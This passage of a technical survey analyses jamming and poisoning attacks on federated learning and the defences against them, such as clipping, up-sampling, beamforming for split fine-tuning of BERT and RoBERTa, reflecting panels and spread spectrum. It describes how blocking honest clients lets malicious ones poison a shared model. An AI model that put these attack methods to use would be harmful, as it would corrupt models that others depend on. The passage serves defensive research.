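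Severi and colleagues then added malicious clients, which relabelled their examples of the chosen class and multiplied their updates by ten. They tested two defences, clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, and up-sampling, described in the previous section, in which the server invites the most useful clients more often. The table gives final accuracy on the chosen class with encrypted traffic. The attacker blocked ten clients and poisoned ten in the digits task, and five of each in the other tasks.

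| | Digits | Clothing | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 47% | 54% |
| Blocking | 76% | 39% | 12% |
| Blocking, with up-sampling | 89% | 71% | 84% |
| Blocking and poisoning | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Both attacks, with clipping | 44% | 36% | 0% |
| Both attacks, with up-sampling | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Both attacks, with both defences | 71% | 69% | 79% |

On the text task, neither defence helps much on its own, but together they raise accuracy above its original level. Part of that gain comes from up-sampling, which gives the model more training on a class that few clients hold and would help even without an attack. The server also needs to know which class to protect and have its own examples of that class.

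The defence depends on the server having more information than the attacker. The two defences together restored the digits task to only 35% when the attacker could read every model. They reached 63% on digits and 77% on text when the server had access only to sums, as in privacy-preserving aggregation.

When the server clips updates, the accuracy losses from blocking and poisoning roughly add. In the digits task, an attacker who could read the models lowered accuracy from 80% to 59% by blocking seven clients and to 66% by poisoning with seven. Doing both lowered it to 40%, a slightly larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Without clipping, poisoning alone did more damage than blocking alone. Blocking was most effective in short training runs, because a model can't start learning a class until it has received some examples. Severi and colleagues averaged the clipped updates, so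 these results don't test the $n-2f$ threshold of a median.

### Data that never arrive

No averaging rule, however robust, can recover the information in blocked updates. Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight, and the best shared weight is the average of their own best values. In one case, all ten have a best value of 2, so the answer is 2. In another, eight have 2 and two have 12, so the answer is 4. If a jammer blocks those last two clients, the server receives eight 2s in both cases. Any rule must then give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

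Su and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, the server invites some clients at random, and an attacker who knows all the data and the whole history then silences up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. In the worst case, the error of any algorithm is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{8(1-\epsilon)}\left(G^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

$G$ measures how much the clients' data differ, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from computing each client's gradient on a small random batch. For general models, the error is the squared length of the gradient after training, which would be zero at the best model. The bound applies however long training runs.

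Silencing a small fraction $\epsilon$ of clients can have a disproportionately large effect. At the best model, the clients' gradients sum to zero. If the silenced clients all have gradients of length $d$, they contribute $\epsilon d^2$ to the average squared gradient. That average can't exceed $G^2$, so $d$ is at most $G/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and removing these clients shifts the sum by at most $\epsilon d=\sqrt{\epsilon}\,G$. Silencing 1% of clients can therefore shift the sum by 10% of $G$ if those clients are unusual enough.

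To exploit the $G$ term in the bound, an attacker only has to find the unusual clients once and keep silencing them, which a jammer can do even when their traffic is encrypted. Exploiting the $\sigma^2$ term requires seeing each round's gradients before deciding whom to silence, so encryption should remove most of that threat.

Su and colleagues also showed that a small change to federated averaging matches the bound up to a constant factor. The server keeps each update's weight fixed instead of dividing by the number of replies, so a missing update counts as "no change". If eight of ten clients are silent, the two that answer get a tenth of the weight each. Ordinary averaging would give them half each, which would let the attacker steer the model by choosing which clients to silence. The server doesn't need to know how many clients the attacker can silence.

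The experiments used CIFAR-10 and synthetic data. In the CIFAR-10 test, 100 clients held very uneven data, the server invited ten per round, and the attacker silenced about eight of those ten. The modified averaging did better than ordinary averaging and a method that reuses old updates, and it clearly beat the geometric median and other Byzantine-robust rules. The comparison isn't quite fair to the robust rules, because their clients took one local step per round while the averaging clients took 25. Still, robust rules have no obvious advantage here, since every update that arrives is honest. The test also goes beyond the theory, whose guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.64 at best. The journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, calls the threat "client silence attacks".

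However, fixed weights do not protect against poisoning, because a malicious client with a tenth of the weight can still send an update large enough to ruin the average. The server would also have to clip updates or combine "no change" entries with a median.

### When redundancy helps

A server can make up for blocked updates only if the same information can reach it another way. Sending each update several times helps only if the jammer sometimes misses. In the example of 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, suppose the jammer blocks each honest transmission with a probability of 80% and leaves the malicious ones alone. In about 80% of rounds, four or fewer honest updates arrive, so the attacker controls at least half of the updates received. If every client sends its update three times and the losses are independent, the chance of losing an honest update falls to 51%. The attacker then reaches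 half in only about 5% of rounds, but the transmissions take three times the airtime.

Inviting more clients per round helps if the jammer can block only a fixed number of updates. In the example with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, if the jammer blocks two honest updates per round, the attacker controls at least half of the remaining updates in 35% of rounds when the server invites ten clients, but in 9% when it invites twenty. If the jammer can block four of the twenty, this rises to 20%. Inviting more clients doesn't help if the jammer can block any number of updates, which may be possible when it is next to the only receiver.

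*Combating Client Dropout in Federated Learning via Friend Model Substitution* (Wang and Xu, 2022) proposes replacing a silent client's update with that of a "friend", a client with similar data. This fails for clients with no friends, which are the ones most worth jamming. It also helps an attacker poison the model. If a malicious client can pass for a blocked client's friend, the server counts the malicious update twice, the second time in place of the blocked client's update.

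Old updates can also fill gaps. *FedAR* reuses each absent client's last update, which keeps honest clients in the count and the malicious share at $f/n$. But its weights rise slightly with the number of rounds a client has been inactive, which a malicious client could exploit by sending one harmful update and then going silent. FedAR also has to store every client's last update. For the 1,663,370-weight classifier from the first section, that takes about 665 megabytes for 100 clients and almost 7 terabytes for a million. FedAWE, the method in *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024), avoids this storage by compensating for the training a client missed, using only a small fixed amount of extra memory.

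Most of this work assumes that clients are absent by chance. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (September 2026) allows each client's probability of being available to change from round to round, but does not include an attacker who chooses which clients are absent. Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2025), in *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout*, described lasting dropout in asynchronous networks without a server as unexplored. A method that waits for a client to return does not help while a jammer keeps blocking that client's updates.

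The server can also hold some clean data, which no jammer can block. FLTrust uses such data to train a reference update, then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference. In Pham and colleagues' simulations, it kept working when most clients were malicious, although those clients retained some weight, particularly late in training. Pham and colleagues' own method, SSVax, also trains deliberately poisoned models on the clean data and rejects updates that resemble them, which works best when the simulated attack matches the real one. Neither method needs an honest majority, so an attacker no longer gains control by blocking honest updates. The global model still lacks the information from the blocked clients, unless the server's data happen to include it.

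### Jamming the training data

In all these cases the honest clients have good data but have trouble delivering what they learned. If the clients learn from radio recordings, interference can also spoil the data before training begins. The main example is spectrum sensing, in which devices without a licence for a frequency band learn to recognise when the licensed user is silent, so that they can transmit in the gaps. *Secure Federated Learning for Cognitive Radio Sensing* (Wasilewska, Bogucka and Poor, 2023) lists two ways to mislead these devices: falsifying a participant's sensing data, and transmitting a fake copy of the licensed user's signal. The second requires no access to any participant.

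*Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary jamming can have the same effect. A jammer near an honest sensor adds noise to the signals the sensor records. The sensor trains on them and sends a correctly authenticated but poisoned update. In the paper's simulation of four mobile-phone channels, jamming reduced the precision of a neural network that detects free channels. Barrage jamming, which spreads the jammer's power over all the channels, corresponds to an untargeted attack on the model, while spot jamming, which concentrates it on one channel, corresponds to a targeted attack.

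In Pham and colleagues' system, each sensor labels its data with the current shared model, then corrects the labels by changing the strongest signals marked "free" to "occupied". They studied malicious participants, not jammers, but this rule seems easy for a jammer to exploit. By transmitting into an empty channel, a jammer would make honest sensors label it "occupied" and train the shared model on that label. The label is partly right during the jamming, since the channel is unusable, but what the model learns from it leads to errors once the jammer has gone.

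In a median, a sensor with spoiled data counts as a compromised client. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious, spoiling the data of 6 others could have the same effect as blocking 12 honest updates. This comparison somewhat overstates the jammer's power, because the jammer can influence a sensor's recordings but can't dictate its update. However, sensors near the same jammer are likely to go wrong in the same direction, so their updates may look like a consistent group. Vo and colleagues cite existing Wi-Fi jammers with a range of 2 to 35 metres, which could cover many sensors in a crowded place.

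The attack can also take little energy. *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) compared jamming a device's data transmissions with interfering only while the device senses the channel. If transmission lasts nine times as long as sensing, interfering during sensing uses 89% less energy, and it reduced the device's throughput by 15% more. The experiment used a single classifier and no federated learning, but the attack also worked on the data used to retrain the classifier.

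If the server rejects updates from jammed sensors, it protects the model from poisoning but, as Vo and colleagues note, loses its information about which channels are free at those locations. Neighbouring sensors may not fill the gap, because the same jammer can reach them. Vo and colleagues suggest checking the data earlier, by having each sensor compare new recordings with its older ones and with the shared model, and leave out those that look jammed. The sensor could then keep contributing from its clean data. However, it is hard to tell a jammer from a new licensed transmitter, which would also look unlike anything the sensor had recorded before.

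## Steering antennas away from a jammer

A receiver with several antennas can remove most of a jammer's signal, which resending a message or relaying it by another route cannot do. This works because a radio wave arriving at an angle reaches the antennas at slightly different times. For example, a server might have two antennas half a wavelength apart. A client's signal from straight ahead reaches both at once, so adding the two antenna outputs doubles it. A signal from a jammer off to the side, in line with the antennas, reaches the second antenna half a cycle late, so the same addition cancels it, however strong it is. Engineers call this technique beamforming, and a direction that the array cancels is a null.

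If the jammer is in a different direction, the server can move the null by shifting the phase of one antenna's output before adding the outputs together. This also weakens the client's signal, and the loss grows as the directions of the client and the jammer get closer. For a client straight ahead, the table gives the share of the client's power that remains when the server cancels the jammer completely.

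| Angle between client and jammer | Two antennas | Eight antennas |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 100% |
| 20° | 26% | 95% |
| 5° | 2% | 34% |
| 2° | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0° | 0% | 0% |

*R-SFLLM* (Djuhera, Andrei and colleagues, 2024) applied beamforming to fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model for a particular task. The models were BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), two language models that are small by current standards. A 2025 revision of the paper added models that handle images as well as text. In both versions, the results were close to those without a jammer.

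### Sending word embeddings to the server

Even a small language model can be too demanding for a phone or sensor to train, so split federated learning divides the model between client and server. A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding. Attention layers then combine the embeddings of a whole passage, and a final layer, the head, produces the answer. In R-SFLLM, the client keeps only the embedding layer, and the server runs the rest.

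In each training step, the client computes the embeddings of some of its text and sends them over the uplink. The server passes them through its part of the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. It then works backwards through its layers, adjusts them, and sends the client the gradient for adjusting its embedding layer. The server has a separate copy of its layers for each client. At the end of each round, federated averaging combines these copies and separately combines the clients' embedding layers.

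A client in ordinary federated learning uploads once per round, but here it uploads at every training step, which gives a jammer many more chances and reveals more about the data. Djuhera and colleagues argue that computing embeddings on the client protects privacy. However, an embedding layer is essentially a table with one entry per word fragment, so a server that holds the table could often recover the text by looking up the nearest entries. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, reviewed attacks on split learning and found gaps in the existing defences. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SflLLM*, combine split learning with low-rank adaptation, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

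Djuhera and colleagues assume that the server trains on jammed embeddings even though they arrive distorted. They model the distortion as Gaussian noise added to the true embedding. This is closer to the analog transmission used in over-the-air aggregation than to packet transmission. In a packet system, the same jammer would prevent the client's data from reaching the server, so the model would not train on corrupted text.

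### From radio error to training loss

The case for the defence rests on two links, one from interference to distorted embeddings and one from distorted embeddings to a worse loss. The first is simple. If the transmitted symbols have unit power and the server uses the best linear filter, each symbol's mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{1+\text{SINR}}.$$

At 20 decibels this is about 0.01, and at 0 decibels it is 0.5. The individual symbol errors add up to $M$, the mean squared error of the whole embedding.

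The second link requires an assumption about how abruptly the loss can change. Many analyses of federated learning assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate everywhere, but this assumption generally fails for transformers such as BERT. Djuhera and colleagues use a weaker condition that lets the gradient change faster where it is already steep. Two lists of constants, $L_0$ and $L_1$, set the limits for each coordinate. The condition applies only to embeddings at most $1/\lVert L_1\rVert_\infty$ apart, where $\lVert L_1\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of $L_1$.

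The resulting bound contains the length of the gradient, which could be very large. Djuhera and colleagues therefore clip gradients at a threshold length $\tau$. Writing $F$ for the loss, $e$ for the true embedding and $\hat e$ for the distorted one, they get

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F(e)-F(\hat e)|\ \le\ \tau\sqrt{M}+\lVert L_0+\tau L_1\rVert_2\,M.$$

If $\tau$ is 1 and the factor in front of the last $M$ is 2, an error of 0.01 can change the loss by at most 0.12 on average, and an error of 0.5 by at most 1.7.

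The proof of this bound requires the distorted embedding to be close to the true one, because its main inequality comes from earlier work that assumes this. Djuhera and colleagues write that clipping makes the bound valid even when the two embeddings are far apart, so that it covers arbitrarily strong jammers. But clipping changes only the gradient that the training algorithm uses. The loss function stays the same and can still rise steeply between the two embeddings.

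The function $F(x)=2^x$ shows the problem in one dimension. It meets the smoothness condition with $L_0=0$ and $L_1=1$ for points at most 1 apart. Its slope at $x=0$ is 0.69, so a threshold of $\tau=1$ leaves the gradient unchanged. For a distorted value at distance $d$ from 0, the bound on the change in $F$ is $d+d^2$. At $d=1$, $F$ changes by 1, which is within the bound of 2. At $d=5$ it changes by 31, which exceeds the bound of 30, and at $d=10$ it changes by 1,023, when the bound is 110.

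The bound therefore covers mild interference, and its requirement that the two embeddings be close can be hard to meet. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, as in the standard version of BERT, each sent as one symbol, and the largest entry of $L_1$ is 1. Keeping even the average squared distance within the limit then requires an SINR of 767, or 28.8 decibels. Individual errors will still sometimes exceed the limit, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. A bound for strong jammers would need a limit on the slope of the loss itself along the whole path between the two embeddings. If that slope never exceeded $\tau$, the loss could change by at most $\tau$ times the distance, and the second term would be unnecessary.

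Even for mild interference, the bound guarantees only that a small radio error causes a small change in the loss. A large radio error need not cause a large change. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that defending the radio link is "not only justified but required". The bound supports the claim that a defense is justified, but the claim that it is required depends on their experiments. The bound also applies to the loss on given embeddings with the model's weights held fixed, so it does not directly describe the model after many rounds of training on distorted data.

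### Cancelling a jammer of unknown strength

To place its nulls well, a server would ideally know the jammer's covariance matrix, which records how strongly the interference reaches each antenna and how it is correlated between antennas. The server can't get this matrix from the jammer, who can change it at will. R-SFLLM needs only the directions from which the jamming arrives, including reflections off walls and other objects. Djuhera and colleagues expect future 6G networks to supply these directions through built-in radio sensing, which works somewhat like radar.

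From the directions, the server builds a cautious substitute for the covariance matrix:

$$\tilde C=\eta\,A A^{H}+\sigma^2 I$$

Each column of $A$ describes how a wave from one sensed direction reaches the antennas, $A^H$ is the conjugate transpose of $A$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise power. The server effectively models the interference as an independent signal of strength $\eta$ from every sensed direction. Andrei, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Sensing-Assisted Receivers for Resilient-By-Design 6G MU-MIMO Uplink* and derived a value of $\eta$ large enough that the substitute never understates the interference. That value depends on the jammer's power, its number of antennas and the strength of its paths, none of which is available to the server. Djuhera and colleagues therefore treat $\eta$ as a setting, and in earlier simulations they found that a value of 10 worked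 for a range of jammer powers.

The value of $\eta$ need not be precise, because the filter approaches an exact null as $\eta$ grows, and an exact null blocks jamming of any power. For a single jamming direction and a large $\eta$, making $\eta$ ten times larger cuts the jamming power that leaks through the filter about a hundredfold. However, the "never understates" guarantee holds only if $\eta$ is large enough for the jammer actually present.

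The system then has to decide which parts of the radio spectrum each client uses, with how much power and in which direction. Solving this exactly is impractical for large systems, so R-SFLLM improves one client's settings at a time:

1. It adds the other clients' current signals to the estimated interference.
2. For each available block of time and frequency, it finds the transmit beam that gives the client the strongest signal relative to that interference.
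3. It assigns the client its best blocks, up to a fixed number.
4. It divides the client's power among those blocks by water-filling, explained below.

The procedure then moves to the next client and repeats the cycle until the settings stop changing, which took fewer than five iterations on average.

Water-filling gives more power to better blocks. Suppose a client has 5 units of power to divide among three blocks, whose signal qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 per unit of power. The inverses of these qualities, 1, 2 and 10, are the floor heights of three sections of a tank. Five units of water fill the tank to a height of 4, so the first block gets 3 units of power, the second gets 2, and the third gets none.

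All of this maximizes the sum of the clients' data rates. That is a natural goal for a mobile network, but the sum can be high even when one client has a poor link, and one poor link can badly degrade a shared model.

### Three clients and a much stronger jammer

In the simulations, three clients each transmitted at 5 dBm (about 3 milliwatts). The jammer had 64 antennas and transmitted at 30 dBm (1 watt), 316 times the power of a client. The central angles of the arriving signals were 20 degrees apart. Djuhera and colleagues gave the jammer complete knowledge of the channels and the system's settings, which it used to concentrate on the client with the strongest link.

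In SST2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In CoNLL-2003 and WNUT17, it finds the names of people, places and the like in a text. WNUT17 is the harder of these two because it is small and full of unusual names. Both are scored by F1, which combines the share of real names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Task and model | No jammer | Jammer, protected | Jammer, unprotected |
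|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT (accuracy) | 91.9% | 92.3% | 50.9% |
| CoNLL-2003, BERT (F1) | about 92% | above 92% | about 10% |
| CoNLL-2003, RoBERTa (F1) | about 93% | about 93% | about 10% |
| WNUT17, RoBERTa (F1) | 54.1% | 43.7% | 23.1% |

On SST2, the unprotected model learned essentially nothing. Positive reviews make up 50.9% of the 872 sentences that researchers usually test on, so the model may have called every review positive. With protection, the jammer's effect disappeared. On WNUT17, the defence recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to jamming. Two of the three clients performed as well as they did without a jammer, but client 3 did not and made the shared model worse. In these simulations, client 3 always had the largest radio error because water-filling gave it a worse share of the spectrum and power.

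Djuhera and colleagues expect that training on more data, and for more than the ten rounds they used, would close the gap. A different objective might close it sooner. One of the receivers in the earlier paper by Andrei and colleagues enforces a minimum SINR for each client. This suits training better than maximizing the total rate, because extra capacity for clients 1 and 2 does not help deliver client 3's data.

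Djuhera and colleagues also jammed only client 1 while BERT trained on SST2. The shared model still failed to recover, although the other two clients had clean links. When Shi and Sagduyu blocked one of ten uplinks, accuracy fell by at most 9.6 points. The results differ partly because one client is a third of the total here. The jammed client also stays in the average with layers trained on noise, whereas a blocked client drops out.

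This suggests two low-overhead protections that Djuhera and colleagues did not test. The server could leave out any client whose SINR is too low, so that the jammer could block that client's update but not corrupt the average. Or it could replace the average of the three copies with a coordinate-wise median, which tolerates one bad copy in three. Krum would not help with only three updates.

### How much noise is too much?

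Some interference always gets past the filter. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that this can even help, because a model trained on slightly distorted embeddings learns not to depend on their exact values. They cite *NEFTune* (2023), which added noise to embeddings during fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues' results show more clearly that the models tolerate noise than that they benefit from it. The protected BERT model beat the version without a jammer by 0.4 points on SST2, which is three or four sentences out of 872 and well within sampling error. On CoNLL-2003, the protected RoBERTa model began at an F1 of about 60% and climbed to the normal level over the rounds. The researchers attribute the climb to the noise exposure, but slower learning would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to train one model with noise and one without, then compare them on distorted embeddings.

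*FedSEA-LLaMA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports tolerance to noise. It split the larger language model LLaMA2 between clients and server and added Gaussian noise to the transmitted values for security, and performance remained comparable to centralized training. However, a jammed client can't choose how much noise is added, as these researchers could.

A small increase in noise may be enough to ruin a model. Djuhera and colleagues also tried a barrage jammer, which spreads its power evenly. Without protection, the three clients' mean squared errors were 5.3, 8.0 and 9.2 decibels, only slightly higher than with protection. But F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell to 51% for BERT and 21% for RoBERTa, while both scored above 92% with protection. Mean squared error is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will do, and a network that aims for the highest tolerable error would risk a sudden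 collapse in performance.

### When the server's information is wrong

The simulated server knew the jammer's directions exactly. A null is narrow, so small errors in direction matter. In the earlier two-antenna example, with a jammer 20 degrees from the client and 316 times as strong, placing the null one degree too far from the client leaves the client's signal only 1.4 times as strong as the jamming that leaks through. More antennas help because the server can then cancel a small range of directions around its estimate.

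The server also has to know each client's channel precisely. It normally measures a channel by having the client send a known signal, and a jammer can transmit during that measurement too. A measurement error would make the server choose beams and blocks poorly, even if it had the jammer's directions right.

An array with eight antennas can separate at most eight signals, and cancelling a single-antenna jammer usually reduces that number by one. Marti and Studer (2023), in *Single-Antenna Jammers in MIMO-OFDM Can Resemble Multi-Antenna Jammers*, proved that the reduction can be much larger. Most modern wireless systems divide their band into narrow subcarriers and begin each symbol with a copy of its end, called the cyclic prefix, to limit interference from echoes. If a jammer omits the prefix and its signal reaches the server with $L$ different delays, cancelling it can reduce the number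 of separable signals on each subcarrier by up to $L$, or to zero if the server has no more than $L$ antennas.

R-SFLLM is less vulnerable to this trick than a design that plans for one null per jammer antenna. It already accounts for every sensed direction, and the echoes come from those directions whatever the jammer transmits. The server must still detect every strong echo and have more antennas than there are jamming directions. Otherwise, the array can reduce the interference but cannot null it exactly.

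When the jammer and client lie in exactly the same direction and each has a single path to the server, the antennas can't separate their signals, because any weighting of the antennas scales both by the same factor. If both signals lose equal power on the way, the client's signal stays 316 times weaker than the jamming. The mean squared error per symbol is then 0.997, almost the same as if the server ignored the transmission and guessed zero.

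The client's signal can still get through if one of its reflections arrives from a direction that the jammer's signal does not. In simulations, Andrei and colleagues got much higher data rates with their filters than without, even when jamming came from the clients' directions. But they concluded that separating signals in space can't guarantee resilience by itself.

R-SFLLM also does not protect the downlink. Djuhera and colleagues assume that the jammer does not attack it, arguing that defences for gradients and for the averaging step already exist. But the two works they cite address privacy. One keeps gradients from leaking data and the other hides individual updates from the server, so neither helps a jammed message get through. The server's antennas can't help much either, because a downlink jammer disrupts reception at the client, which may have only one or two antennas. In Shi and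 Sagduyu's experiments, the worst downlink attack was far more harmful than the worst uplink attack. A split model also needs the downlink at every training step.

Finally, the clients have to be honest. A malicious client transmits from an approved direction, so the system gives it a beam and a share of the spectrum and delivers its false embeddings accurately. The loss bound doesn't cover this case because it compares an embedding only with a distorted copy of itself.

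### Steering with a reflecting panel

Large antenna arrays are expensive, and the receiver electronics behind each antenna account for much of the cost. A cheaper alternative is a reconfigurable intelligent surface, which is a panel of passive elements that each reflect radio waves with an adjustable delay. An operator can set the delays so that the reflections add up or cancel at the server.

*Combating Interference for Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a panel to protect over-the-air aggregation. The method adjusts each element to suit the combined channels of all the clients, without trying to locate the jammer. The clients' reflections then tend to arrive in phase. A jammer at another location has an unrelated channel, so its reflections arrive with random phases and largely cancel.

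In their formulas, each client's signal grows in proportion to the number of elements $N$, while the jammer's grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. With 20 clients and 256 elements, each client's signal adds up to about 45 units on average, and a jammer with the same power and path losses typically reaches 11. With 1,024 elements, the figures are about 180 and 23. After the server scales the sum back to an average, the squared error from interference falls in proportion to $1/N$.

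The clients need only the average strength of their channels, and the method relies on statistics about the jammer, not knowledge of its channel. The server, however, must know exactly how each client's signal reaches the panel and how the panel's reflections reach the server. R-SFLLM also needs precise measurements of the clients.

Shi, Yao and colleagues also chose a different goal from R-SFLLM, which aims for a low mean squared error. They first require an unbiased estimate, one whose errors average out to zero, and then try to reduce the error. They do so because a server facing overwhelming interference can minimize its squared error by keeping its estimate near zero, which stalls training. For example, if the gradient is 10 and the received value is nearly all noise, an estimate near 0 may be the best available, with a squared error of about 100. An unbiased estimate fluctuates more,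 but it moves the model in the right direction on average.

Two methods give every client equal weight. In the first, clients with good channels reduce their power to match the weakest, which makes the average more accurate when interference is mild. In the second, every client transmits at full power and the panel is set to favour the weaker ones, which suppresses strong interference better. In simulations with 20 clients, 10 interferers and very uneven image data, both clearly outperformed the other methods for choosing the panel's settings. A panel of 256 elements also did better than a server with 64 antennas and no panel. Eight possible delay settings per element should work almost as well as continuous adjustment.

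The interferers in those simulations had the same power limit as the clients. One jammer with 316 times a client's power, like the one in the R-SFLLM simulations, would add about 32 times as much squared error as ten of those interferers at similar distances. Keeping the error constant would take about 8,100 elements instead of 256. In principle, a null avoids this problem because it cancels a signal regardless of its power.

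The errors also average out only if the channels keep changing. On a factory floor where nothing moves, the panel's settings and the jammer's channel would stay the same from round to round. A jammer that kept sending the same signal could then push every update in the same direction.

Shi, Yao and colleagues further assume that buildings or trees block the direct path to the server, so all signals arrive via the panel. This is reasonable for clients with poor coverage, since the panel is installed to serve them. But an attacker can choose where to place a jammer, and if the jammer has a direct path to the server, its signal can reach the server without going through the panel.

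The jammer could also be next to a client. Their channels to the panel would then be similar, so settings that strengthen the client's signal would also strengthen the jamming. Neither a panel nor an antenna array can do much about this, so the client's signal has to differ from the jammer's in something other than direction, such as a secret code that spreads it over a wide band.

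## Spreading the signal to suppress interference

In spread spectrum, a shared code can separate the clients' signals from a jammer's even when they all arrive from the same direction. Engineers developed the technique in the Second World War to resist jamming, and 3G networks later used it to let many phones share a frequency band. *Spectrum Breathing* (Wang, Huang and Eldar, 2023) applies it to over-the-air aggregation. Spreading normally takes extra bandwidth, so the method makes room by sending only a random part of each update. Each round then takes no more airtime than before, but training needs more rounds.

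### A code that the server can undo

The sender multiplies each number by a pseudo-noise sequence, a random-looking list of +1s and −1s, to produce a series of short signals called chips. The receiver multiplies the incoming chips by the same sequence and takes the average. Multiplying twice by the same sign changes nothing, so the original number comes back. The interference is multiplied only once, so its sign flips at random from chip to chip and much of it cancels out in the average.

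Suppose two clients send 3 and 1, the spreading sequence is + + − + − + − +, and a jammer adds 10 to every chip. The server receives 14 wherever the sequence has a plus and 6 wherever it has a minus. Multiplying by the sequence turns the 6s into −6s, and the average of five 14s and three −6s is 6.5. The correct sum is 4, so the error is 2.5. Without spreading, the server would have received 14, an error of 10.

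Other sequences would have left a larger or smaller error. On average, a random sequence of length $G$ divides the interference power by $G$. Engineers call $G$ the processing gain. A gain of 8 cuts the interference power to one eighth, a reduction of about 9 decibels.

In a 3G network, phones use different sequences so that the base station can tell them apart. In Spectrum Breathing, all clients use the same sequence, so the server recovers the sum of their numbers. The server processes everything it receives in the same way, so it does not need to know the jammer's channel or direction, whereas R-SFLLM has to sense where the jamming comes from.

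### Making room by dropping coordinates

One round works as follows:

1. The server picks a random set of coordinates and a new pseudo-noise sequence for each, and broadcasts both.
2. Each client computes its gradient and drops every coordinate outside that set, which is known as pruning.
3. Each client scales the remaining numbers to a standard power and corrects for its own channel. Clients with very weak channels sit the round out.
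4. The clients spread their numbers and transmit at the same time.
5. The server despreads the sum, reverses the scaling and fills in zeros for the dropped coordinates.
6. The server broadcasts the resulting gradient, and every client uses it to update its model.

For a model with 8,000 weights and a spreading factor of 8, the clients send 1,000 coordinates as eight chips each. The resulting 8,000 chips take as many transmissions as sending every coordinate once.

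All clients have to drop the same coordinates, because the channel adds whatever they send at the same moment. If each client kept its own largest coordinates, the server would receive sums of unrelated numbers. Wang and colleagues had the clients send full gradients every other round and use the average to choose the most important coordinates for the next round. This did no better than random pruning. The full rounds took up airtime, and the choice was already out of date when the clients used it.

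Random pruning slows training but loses no information permanently, since a coordinate dropped in one round can be sent in a later one. To estimate the delay, Wang and colleagues cite a result on block coordinate descent, a method that updates one randomly chosen block of weights at a time. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of blocks, so sending one eighth of the coordinates makes the bound about eight times as large. Total airtime could grow by the same factor. The result assumes convex losses and no interference, and the actual delay may be shorter than the bound.

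### How far to spread

Increasing $G$ suppresses more interference but also drops more of the gradient. Let $A$ be the squared length of the clients' average gradient and $B$ the squared error that the interference would cause without spreading. The expected squared error in one round is then

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)A+\frac{B}{G^2}.$$

The interference term falls as $1/G^2$ because each coordinate contains less interference and the clients send fewer coordinates. The total error is smallest at $G=2B/A$. The table shows the errors as multiples of $A$ when $B=4A$.

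| Factor G | Coordinates sent | Error from dropping | Error from interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.97 | less than 0.01 | 0.97 |

A factor of 8 gives the lowest error, but this is only 6% below the error of 1.00 from sending nothing. Raising the factor from 8 to 16 barely changes the total error but could double the number of rounds, so squared error is a poor guide to training speed.

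Wang and colleagues derive this error measure from a bound on the probability that training fails to get within a chosen distance of the best model. The bound assumes that all clients' gradients follow the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, which neural networks' losses are not. It also requires the average error per round to stay below a limit, the length of the shortest gradient that the assumptions allow at the target distance. Farther out, the gradient is longer, and dropping seven eighths of it causes an error of 94% of its length. Once the model is more than about 7% beyond the target distance, that error alone exceeds the limit. The bound therefore offers little assurance when training starts far from the best model, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

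### Fixed and adaptive versions

The fixed version uses one factor throughout training. The server can calculate it without knowing the gradients or how many clients will transmit in a given round:

$$G=\frac{12}{K^2\xi^2}\cdot\frac{P_I}{P_0}$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $\xi$ the share of them expected to transmit, and $P_I/P_0$ the ratio of the interference power to the power of one client's received signal. The server therefore needs to know how strong the interference is, but not its channel. A jammer could exploit this by staying quiet while the server measures and then raising its power.

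In the adaptive version, each client also uploads two numbers per round, the squared length of its gradient and the variance of the gradient's coordinates. The server averages both over the clients, counts the $m$ clients that are transmitting and calculates

$$G=\frac{2}{m^2}\cdot\frac{P_I}{P_0}\cdot\frac{D\,V^2}{\alpha^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of weights, $V^2$ the average variance and $\alpha^2$ the average squared length.

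The gradient statistics in this factor nearly cancel out, although Wang and colleagues present it as adapting to the state of training. For any gradient, $D$ times the variance of its coordinates equals its squared length minus $D$ times the square of the coordinates' mean. The last fraction therefore can't exceed 1, and it is close to 1 whenever positive and negative coordinates roughly balance. The factor then depends almost entirely on how many clients are transmitting.

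The formula also uses the average of the clients' squared gradient lengths where it should use the squared length of their average gradient. If two clients have gradients of 10 and −8, the average gradient is 1, with a squared length of 1, but the server calculates 82. With non-IID data, this error makes the factor too small.

### Training against interference 200 times as strong

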